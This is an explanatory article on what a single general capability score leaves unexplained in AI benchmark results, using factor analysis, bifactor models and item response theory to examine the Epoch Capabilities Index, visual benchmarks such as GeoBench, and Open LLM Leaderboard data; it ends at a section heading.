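# What a general capability score leaves unexplained in AI benchmarks of science, languages and vision

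## How benchmark scores are split into general, domain and error parts

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks cover subjects such as school arithmetic, molecular biology, translation and chart reading. Scores tend to be correlated across subjects, so a language model that beats its rivals on a history exam will usually beat them on a law exam too. Capability indices rely on this correlation to combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Forecasters use such numbers to extrapolate progress, and a risk assessor may use one instead of testing for particular dangerous skills.

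Both uses assume that whatever the single number fails to predict is either small or meaningless. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate, and proposed one underlying variable, general intelligence, to explain why. The methods based on his proposal can be applied to AI models with little change in the mathematics, though the data pose some new problems.

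### Why scores on different benchmarks correlate

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests, from grade-school math to US history. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average of 0.73. Among people, different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. Scores on newer and more practical benchmarks are also positively correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve. Four of these benchmarks were designed to imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

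Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, partly because larger models do better at nearly everything. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model) correlated at 0.54 with general performance. Rival companies also train similar architectures on overlapping collections of internet text, and later models benefit from better methods, whatever the subject of the test.

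The general factor is the one statistical dimension that best accounts for models' scores rising and falling together. It does not require a single faculty of intelligence in the models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical regularity in a table of scores from a single mechanism that causes it, and notes that theories built on many small overlapping processes can account for the regularity without that mechanism.

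### Factor analysis, principal components and item response theory

Factor analysis starts from standardised scores, rescaled so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of how far the models' scores spread) of 1. With a single factor, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j G_i + r_{ij}$$

where $G_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading, meaning how strongly its scores follow the factor, and $r_{ij}$ is the residual, the part of the score that the general factor does not predict. Nobody observes $G$ directly. But if the residuals of different benchmarks are unrelated, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 must correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An analyst can therefore work backwards, looking for the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the data.

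Squaring a benchmark's loading on a factor gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms "communality" for the share that the common factors explain together and "uniqueness" for the rest. Ilić and Gignac averaged the squares of their twelve general-factor loadings (7.87 / 12) and found that the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, with every loading above 0.76.

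The number of factors an analyst keeps depends a good deal on the stopping rule. A strict rule called parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more than a factor from random data of the same shape would, and on AI leaderboards it tends to keep one. Maimon and colleagues applied looser rules to 60 models and 44 tasks and kept eight. Even when the strict rule keeps only one factor, the remaining variation may not all be noise. Zhu's data met the strict rule for a single factor, yet three factors predicted a held-out economic benchmark slightly better than one did with the linear prediction methods that worked best. With tree-based methods, one factor predicted better than three.

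Principal component analysis (PCA) is similar to factor analysis and often serves the same purpose. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, but it has no error term. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA in effect treats all variance as common variance, so the effects of a benchmark's odd phrasing or strict answer format are included in the estimate of capability. Percentages from the two methods are also not interchangeable. In Zhu's data, the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, while the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, which is only part of the total.

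Item response theory (IRT) goes down to the single question. In its three-parameter form the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty, $c$ the chance of guessing right and $a$ the discrimination, which sets how steeply success rises with ability. On a question with four options ($c$ = 0.25), a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. One unit of ability more takes it to about 80% if $a$ is 1, and to about 91% if $a$ is 2. Discrimination thus does the job that a loading does in factor analysis. The multidimensional form of IRT replaces the one ability with a weighted sum of several, and it then faces the same choice about what those several should be.

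### The bifactor model

One answer to that choice is to keep the general factor and look for structure in what it leaves behind. In a bifactor model each question, or each benchmark, depends on the general factor and on one further factor that is uncorrelated with it:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda^{G}_{j} G_i + \lambda^{D}_{j} D_i + u_{ij}$$

A score is the general loading times general ability, plus the domain loading times domain ability, plus a remainder. $G_i$ is defined as before. $D_i$ is model $i$'s ability in one domain, such as biology, relative to what its general ability predicts, so a strong model can have a negative $D$ and still know more biology than a weak one. $\lambda^{D}_{j}$ measures how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on this domain factor. The remainder $u_{ij}$ is not shared with other benchmarks. Two benchmarks from different domains correlate only through $G$, while two from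 the same domain also correlate through $D$, and this extra correlation is the evidence for a domain factor.

A language exam for people shows that such a factor can be statistically detectable but matter little in practice. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, analysed 17,227 people's answers to 25 grammar and 25 vocabulary questions in English. The bifactor model fitted better than a one-factor model. But the average loadings on the grammar and vocabulary factors were only 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.50 on the general factor, and Dunn and McCray estimated that the two skills explained around 5% of the variance. They saw no compelling reason to report separate scores.

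Ilić and Gignac got a less lopsided result with language models. Besides the general factor, they found a second factor shared by the tests of knowledge and reading, though they had expected four such factors. Its average loading was 0.50, which means it explains a quarter of the variance in those tests or somewhat more.

### A worked example with two biology tests

Suppose two biology tests each load 0.7 on a general factor estimated from a wide range of other benchmarks. The tests correlate with each other at 0.75, and each has a reliability of 0.90, meaning that 90% of the variance in its scores would recur if someone repeated the measurement.

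The general factor explains 0.7² = 0.49 of each test's variance. If general ability were the only thing the two tests shared, their correlation would also be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Their correlation is 0.75, so the additional 0.26 must come from something else they share. Reliable variance totals 0.90, so 0.90 − 0.49 − 0.26 = 0.15 is reliable but specific to each test, and the remaining 0.10 is error. The test-specific part might come from a heavy reliance on laboratory protocols or an awkward answer format.

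| Part of each test's variance | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.49 | 0.7 squared |
| Biology domain factor | 0.26 | 0.75 − 0.49 |
| Test-specific variance | 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.49 − 0.26 |
| Error | 0.10 | 1 − 0.90 |

The general factor leaves 0.51 of the variance unexplained. The true domain part is 0.26, so counting the whole residual as "biology skill" would make the domain part look about twice as large as it is.

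The partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two tests' residuals, is 0.26/0.51, or about 0.51. The residual variance, the partial correlation and the domain loading (the square root of 0.26) are different quantities that all happen to be about 0.51 with these figures. Error makes up 0.10 of the 0.51 residual variance, so the partial correlation could not have exceeded 0.41/0.51, or about 0.80, even if the two tests measured exactly the same biology.

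The split is sensitive to the general loading. If the loading were 0.8, the general part would be 0.64 and the domain part would shrink to 0.11. If it were 0.6, the domain part would be 0.39. An estimate of biology skill therefore depends heavily on benchmarks unrelated to biology, because they determine the general factor.

The example also assumes that the two tests have equal loadings on the domain factor. The data determine only the product of these loadings, 0.26. Loadings of 0.60 and 0.43 would give the same product, but the domain share would then be 0.36 for one test and 0.19 for the other. With a third biology test, each loading could be estimated separately, since three pairs of tests give three equations for three loadings. Psychometricians also prefer to have at least three measures per factor. For example, *Exploring the factor structure of the Health of the Nation Outcomes Scale*,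 a psychiatric study, describes specific factors as resting on three or more items each.

### Why one benchmark per domain is not enough

Without the second biology test, the 0.75 is no longer available. The general part is still 0.49 and the reliable residual is still 0.41, but the data can't be used to separate the part of that residual due to biology from the part specific to the one test. Without a reliability figure, the error can't be separated out either. Adachi (2022), in *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model*, divides a score into a common part, a specific part and an error, and shows that the usual form of factor analysis gives the specific part and the error only as a sum.

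Random error averages out over repeated runs, but test-specific variance remains, and it may reflect a narrow skill that matters in its own right. *Part II*, an article on Cronbach's alpha, a widely used reliability coefficient, argues that a component specific to one item behaves mathematically like random error. That is a fair point within a single analysis of one set of scores, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what a model can do.

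The same difficulty affects bifactor studies in which each specific factor covers only one benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted a bifactor model and five alternatives to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The bifactor model predicted held-out answers with a slightly smaller average error than the others. But each of its specific factors is built from the questions in a single benchmark, so these factors cannot show whether a second test of the same subject would give similar results.

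Benchmarks of the same subject do not always agree closely. The lowest correlation in Ilić and Gignac's table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Both sets are short, so noise lowers the correlation, but with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87 they could still have correlated at up to 0.80. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the mathematics benchmarks OlympiadBench and OmniMath rank models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.99. AIME 2024, a competition exam, has a tau of only about 0.62 to 0.71 with the other mathematics sets. The paper attributes this to AIME's difficulty, but an exam with so few questions would also be less reliable. Either way, the apparent size of a "mathematics factor" would depend on which pair of benchmarks an analyst used.

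### What happens when old and new models share a table

Combining models from different years can raise the general share of the variance, a problem with no close parallel in human testing. Suppose the shares of 0.49, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.10 in the example describe models from one year, and the analyst adds an equal number of older models whose lower general ability puts them two standard deviations behind on both tests. The gap between the generations adds as much variance as each generation had by itself, and all of it counts as general. The general share rises from 0.49 to about 0.75, and the biology share falls from 0.26 to 0.13 even though no model's knowledge of biology has changed. The correlation between the tests rises from 0.75 to about 0.88.

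Real tables mix model generations in this way. Krakauer remarks that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations. Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold the study had set in advance. Kearns instead adjusted for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Both corrections weaken the general factor but do not eliminate it.

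Later models really are better, as Zhu points out, so adjusting for date removes that progress along with the artefact. The adjusted figures are more relevant for comparing models from the same year. For questions about progress over several years, the unadjusted figures are suitable, but they are not evidence that the models of a given year differ in only one respect.

Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models down to 591 for this reason and got very similar results from two larger selections. This similarity gives some support to the overall pattern, but less to the precision of any one loading.

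### Three questions for any residual

To show that models have some skill in biology, Swahili or reading diagrams that their general ability does not explain, researchers have to answer three questions.

Evidence on whether the residual is reliable comes from repeated runs, or from checking whether different halves of a test agree. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, but the shortest, with 29 questions, had a reliability of 0.72. Such figures measure consistency between questions, so they miss any error that affects a whole test at once, such as a prompt format that one family of models handles badly.

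Testing whether the part of a score that general capability leaves unexplained is shared across a domain takes at least two tests of that domain, preferably three, by different makers and run on the same models. Such data are scarcer than one would expect from the number of published benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) places hundreds of models on one capability scale, but its table of residual correlations was too sparse for factor analysis because different benchmarks cover such different sets of models.

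A residual can be reliable and shared without changing over time, as it would if one company's models were always somewhat better at biology than their general ability implied. An independent progress path is improvement in one domain over time that general capability cannot predict. The size of a residual at one date cannot be used to determine whether such a path exists or how fast progress is. That requires dated scores, and even they may not be enough, because general capability and date are hard to separate. The two correlate at 0.88 across the 757 dated models in *The Price of Intelligence*, which leaves few models that are unusually strong or weak for their date and could show whether a domain's scores change with general capability or with date.

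## Prediction errors of the Epoch Capabilities Index on visual benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a formula to convert a model's single capability score into an expected score on every benchmark in the index. The formula has no term for vision or any other domain, so if some models read images better than their general capability implies, the difference can only appear as an error in their predicted scores on visual tests.

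### How the index predicts a score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This is the item response formula without the guessing term, and with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there.

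Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

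For the first fit, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The method can handle the missing scores as long as enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

Epoch AI has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and gives each benchmark its own noise level. If $\mu$ is the predicted score and $s_b$ is the noise level of benchmark $b$, the expected spread of actual scores around the prediction is $2s_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. This spread equals $s_b$ when the predicted score is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%.

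The noise term covers everything in a visual benchmark's scores that general capability doesn't predict. If a benchmark ranks models in an unusual order because it measures a real visual skill, the fit assigns it a higher noise level, and its scores then have less influence on the models' ECI values. The noise term therefore combines the domain, test-specific and error parts of a score, which a bifactor model tries to separate.

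All slopes in the current version are positive, so a model with a higher ECI should score higher on every benchmark. The formula therefore can't represent a case where one model is better at coding and another is better at images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. The limitation is even clearer when people are included on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

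### How few of the benchmarks are visual

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports ECI values for 264 models. (The index's overview page gives the number of benchmarks as 41, apparently from an earlier version.) Judging by their names and subjects, only two of the 59 are devoted to vision, and none is devoted to biology, chemistry or a language other than English.

| Subject | Benchmarks devoted to it | Examples of benchmarks that include some of it |
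|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2: GeoBench and VPCT | OSWorld (operating a computer), ScienceQA (school science, partly with pictures) |
| Biology | 0 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, ScienceQA |
| Chemistry | 0 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, ScienceQA |
| Languages other than English | 0 | None apparent from the list |

GeoBench tests whether a model can tell where in the world a photograph was taken. In VPCT, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, the model has to predict which bucket a ball will land in from each of 100 drawings of a ball above ramps and buckets. According to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, three volunteers each got all 100 right. The first version of the index also included VideoMME, a test of video understanding, which is not on the current list. Vision has thus gone from three benchmarks out of 38 to two out of 59. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath alone has four entries, for the old and new versions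 of its two difficulty levels.

With so few visual tests, even a large visual weakness will barely change the ECI of a model also evaluated on twenty tests of other kinds. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They removed a random part of the collection 100 times and measured how fast capability rose each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the overall trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. But the collection is mostly non-visual, and so were the random selections from it, so the check can't show what an index with twenty visual benchmarks would look like.

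### Overall fit and rank correlations

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores on each benchmark. R², the share of the variance in actual scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. By this measure, general capability leaves on average 19% to 29% of the variance in these benchmarks unexplained, including variance from measurement error.

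These figures probably make the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is. The formula predicts scores that were already used to estimate each model's capability, and the fit has 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. Ho and colleagues report an overall R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098 alongside a ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the data and predicts it from the rest. The squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The overall R² is higher than the averages for single benchmarks partly because it also reflects how well the formula predicts differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

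Epoch AI has also published a matrix of rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. Epoch's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and its description of the analysis swaps the two medians. The shorter summary, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives 15 benchmarks. It also reports the higher median for benchmarks from the same category, which is more plausible.

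A rough subtraction, as in the biology example, gives a typical domain share of 0.79 − 0.68, or about 11%. This is probably too low for models released around the same time, because Epoch's data mix old and new models. For example, the scores for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Some of the correlations are also very imprecise, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, swapping the first and third in one test's ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.6. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for vision, so the 0.68 is weak evidence about how well a visual test would agree with the rest.

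### GeoBench, Gemini and Claude

Ho and colleagues single out GeoBench as one of the exceptions to the formula. Google's Gemini models scored higher on it than predicted, and several of Anthropic's Claude models scored lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Gemini 2.0 Flash instead scored lower than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

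Some of the GeoBench error must be due to chance. The index uses the percentage of photographs for which a model names the right country. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, most models were tested on 100 photographs, but some of the more expensive ones were tested on as few as 20. If a model's true success rate is 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points with 100 photographs and about 10 points with 20. A model tested on 20 photographs could easily miss its predicted score by 15 points through chance alone.

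Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, because sampling error should push some Gemini models above their predictions and others below, and do the same to Claude models. Deliberate preparation for this test also seems unlikely. Ho and colleagues looked for published results from eight AI developers on each benchmark and found none for GeoBench or VPCT.

A separate trial published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, provides some support for Google's advantage at this task. Graders scored 24 AI tools from 0 to 10 on how precisely they located a set of photographs, and Google AI Mode came first overall. AI Mode is a search product, so its result may reflect web search as well as the underlying model.

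But the trial tests the same narrow skill as GeoBench, so it makes the residual look more reliable without showing that Gemini is better at images in general. Finding a location from a photograph takes a lot of knowledge about number plates, vegetation, architecture and scripts. Familiarity with Street View images could also have helped, because Google runs Street View and GeoGuessr, the online game that inspired GeoBench, uses its images. A model could be excellent at locating photographs and still have trouble following a ball down a ramp. If the GeoBench residual came from a visual domain factor, the same models should also do better than predicted on VPCT and VideoMME.

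### What is left after the first principal component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for shared residuals of this kind by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had several reasoning settings, he took the highest score.

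Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This step can create some of the structure that the analysis then finds. Those five models tend to have similar general capability to the model with the gap, so the filled-in scores will fit the general trend better than real ones might. For a Claude model, they may also be other Claude models, in which case the procedure fills the gaps with Claude's typical pattern of scores.

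The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Burnham reports its weights for twelve benchmarks. The weights are all positive and similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. These benchmarks make up 80% of the component's total weight, and none is primarily a visual test.

Most of the other half looks like noise. In Burnham's parallel analysis, the components from the third onwards were about as large as those from random tables. The second was borderline, and even that may slightly overstate its significance if the random tables did not go through the same gap-filling.

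The half of the variance outside the first component can include real skill specific to one benchmark as well as error, and Burnham's analysis cannot separate the two. This variance "looks like noise" in the sense that its components are no larger than those in random data. Skills that only one benchmark measures would fit that description, because they are unrelated to each other, like the columns of a random table. Even if GeoBench measured, with perfect reliability, a geography skill that no other benchmark required, that skill would not produce a larger component. The analysis does show little sign of large domain factors shared by many benchmarks.

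The borderline second component has these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will land | −0.28 |
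| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Models at the positive end do better than their general capability suggests on agentic tasks, which require a series of actions, and worse on video, ball-and-ramp puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this profile as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Claude, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

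The component is probably not a general vision factor with the sign reversed, although the two visual tests, VideoMME and VPCT, do move together. Squared weights in a component add up to 1, and the four agentic tests account for about 54% of the total, compared with about 20% for VideoMME and VPCT. The OSUniverse and OSWorld papers also describe these tests as benchmarks for multimodal agents, which work with images as well as text, yet both tests have the opposite sign to VideoMME and VPCT. A measure of general visual ability would be unlikely to separate two kinds of task that both involve images.

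It also doesn't match the GeoBench result very well. GeoBench is not among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights. The five models at the opposite end from Claude were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o, whereas the models that scored higher than predicted on GeoBench were Google's. In both findings, Claude models of this period were relatively weak on some visual tests. Those models are successive releases from one company, so they are closer to one case than to five independent ones.

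The ADeLe Team, researchers who advocate a rival method that rates tasks against predefined abilities, point out that such an analysis finds no factor for a skill that nearly all the models in the sample have or nearly all lack. They also note that Burnham's benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and mathematics. If every model were equally bad at some kind of visual reasoning, the scores would hardly vary and the analysis would find no visual component, however important the weakness was in practice.

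### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay for all of the work at once.

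Either world would produce strong correlations between benchmarks, so the first component can't distinguish them. Burnham regards the second component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The second component, if it is real, is evidence against the strictest version of the deep reading, in which developers can change only general capability. That version was never very plausible. A milder version, in which there is one broad ability and specialised training adds some extra benefit, would also produce a large first component and a small second one.

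The small size of the second component is harder to interpret, because it depends on both how separate the abilities are and how much companies' priorities differ. If the correlation between abilities is contingent on companies' investments, scores on two kinds of task diverge only when companies invest in them in different proportions. If all the large developers bought similar amounts of coding, mathematics and image data, the analysis would still show one big component even if the abilities were entirely separate. Scores from finished models aren't enough to distinguish between these two factors.

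Later results suggest that company profiles can change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which uses a separate index for each domain, found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations, while its deficit in mathematics had shrunk to within one ECI point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have started to invest more in mathematics, which would fit the view that these profiles depend on companies' choices, or a general improvement in reasoning may have helped mathematics most.

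Burnham thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent view than his second component, though he adds that this training could still generalise well to other tasks. He suggests testing the view more directly by finding a benchmark of something unusual that developers have not trained for and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, which would make any collection of unusual tests look less related to general capability than it should.

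If the deep reading is right, visual scores should keep rising with the index even at a company that makes no special effort on images. If the contingent reading is right, they will rise only while companies keep funding work on images, and an ECI forecast based mainly on mathematics, coding and text would not reflect an end to that funding.

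## Knowledge and graduate science on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The ECI measures science knowledge only through mixed tests such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond, so its prediction errors can't show whether some models know more science than their general capability implies. The Open LLM Leaderboard allows a closer look because its host, Hugging Face, ran thousands of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) through the same benchmarks and published their answers to individual questions. The 2024 version included GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and physics.

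### An early knowledge-and-reading factor

The first large factor analysis of such data came before GPQA joined the leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models taken from Hugging Face in March 2024. They had predicted four separate abilities beneath a general factor: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. That factor model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a simpler one with only the general factor and a weaker factor, with an average loading of 0.50, for the tests of knowledge and reading.

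This second factor covers knowledge in general, and there is no sign of a separate science factor. One of the knowledge tests combined MMLU questions on medical genetics, clinical knowledge, ageing and sexuality, while another combined international law, business ethics and philosophy. Models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.98. Each test had a reliability of 0.97, so the correlation could hardly have been higher even if both had measured the same thing. However, the sample mixed very weak models with much stronger ones, which could have hidden a small medical advantage among models of similar strength.

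The knowledge-and-reading factor had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of parameters, compared with 0.54 for the general factor. Its rank correlation with the number of parameters was higher, at 0.42, because the relationship is curved. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 to 15 billion parameters, then fluctuated, and showed essentially no link to size beyond 45 billion. Few models were that large, so the flat part of the curve is less certain than the steep part.

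### Six structures for the same answers

Hardy and colleagues used a larger and harder set of tests. Their data cover 4,287 models submitted by 13 March 2025. The six benchmarks were GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a more difficult version of MMLU), BBH (difficult tasks, mostly multi-step reasoning), MATH Level 5 (hard school mathematics), MuSR (reasoning that combines many pieces of information without strict logic) and IFEval (following instructions in ways a program can check).

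Hardy and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers to individual questions instead of benchmark averages. Fitting all roughly 88 million answers at once was not feasible, so they drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark 400 times, fitted six competing structures to each sample and pooled the results.

| Structure | What it assumes | Fit to correlations (CFI) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
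|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.344 | 0.95 |
| General factor only | One ability for everything | 0.760 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | General ability acts only through the benchmark abilities | 0.803 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.804 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | General ability plus one unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.843 | 0.95 |
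| Correlated bifactor | As bifactor, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.886 | 0.77 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a structure that fits no better than assuming no two questions are correlated. The AUC is the probability that a structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

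The bifactor model is the only one that does well in both columns. The correlated bifactor model fits the correlations better but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests that it overfits the sample. The model with independent factors predicts well, but it implies that skill at one benchmark is unrelated to skill at another, which the correlations contradict. The hierarchical model comes closest to the bifactor model, trailing it by 0.04 on the first measure and 0.01 on the second.

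Hardy and colleagues also found that the bifactor model fitted significantly better than each of the four simpler structures in every sample of questions. But with thousands of language models in the data, even a trivial improvement is statistically significant. None of the structures reaches the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95, and all underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and nobody has established whether they do so for language models. The bifactor model is a reasonable choice for separating general ability from the rest, but these results don't show that language models' abilities actually divide this way.

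### How each factor changes with model size

After choosing the bifactor model, Hardy and colleagues estimated how each ability depends on a language model's number of parameters. They controlled for how developers had tuned each model and who had submitted it. Controlling for the submitter matters because differences between submitters accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as differences between model architectures.

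Each slope $\beta$ in the table below is the change in an ability when a model has ten times as many parameters. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of that ability. The reliability of the slope is

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of the slope across repeated samples of questions. The last column solves this formula for $\tau$.

| Ability | Slope | Reliability of slope | Implied spread of slope |
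|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro's own factor | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| MATH Level 5's own factor | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPQA's own factor | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MuSR's own factor | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BBH's own factor | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| IFEval's own factor | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raises general ability by about one unit. It also makes a model about half a unit better at MMLU-Pro than its general ability predicts. GPQA scores rise with size too, but almost entirely because general ability rises.

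GPQA's slope has low reliability because it is near zero, and the formula gives a low value to any such slope, however precise the estimate. With a spread of 0.14, the slope would seldom be more than a third of a unit, so its low reliability is not a sign that it might really be large. MMLU-Pro's slope is less precise than GPQA's in absolute terms, with a spread of 0.45, which is almost as large as the slope itself. Broad knowledge is still linked to size on average, but the strength of the link an analyst finds depends heavily on which questions are in the sample.

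A natural explanation for that link is that a larger network has more weights in which to store facts, and a model that retains more facts scores higher on an exam covering many subjects. Hardy and colleagues interpret the result this way, as a sign that scale improves scores on knowledge-heavy tests beyond its effect on general capability.

The early study's results match theirs for small models but not clearly for large ones. Its regression fits a straight line against the logarithm of size, so it would not reveal a plateau like the one Ilić and Gignac saw above 15 billion parameters. The line rises as much from 1 to 10 billion parameters as from 10 to 100 billion, even though the slope of 0.52 could come mostly from smaller models. The tests also differ, and knowing more facts may keep raising scores on a harder exam after it has stopped helping on an easier one.

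In Kearns's analysis of the leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. If so, removing the general factor removes most of the effect of size from every benchmark. This would explain the small slopes for the five benchmarks other than MMLU-Pro, including GPQA, whose residual is flat, but MMLU-Pro's slope would still need a separate explanation.

### Whether GPQA's own factor is reasoning, science or neither

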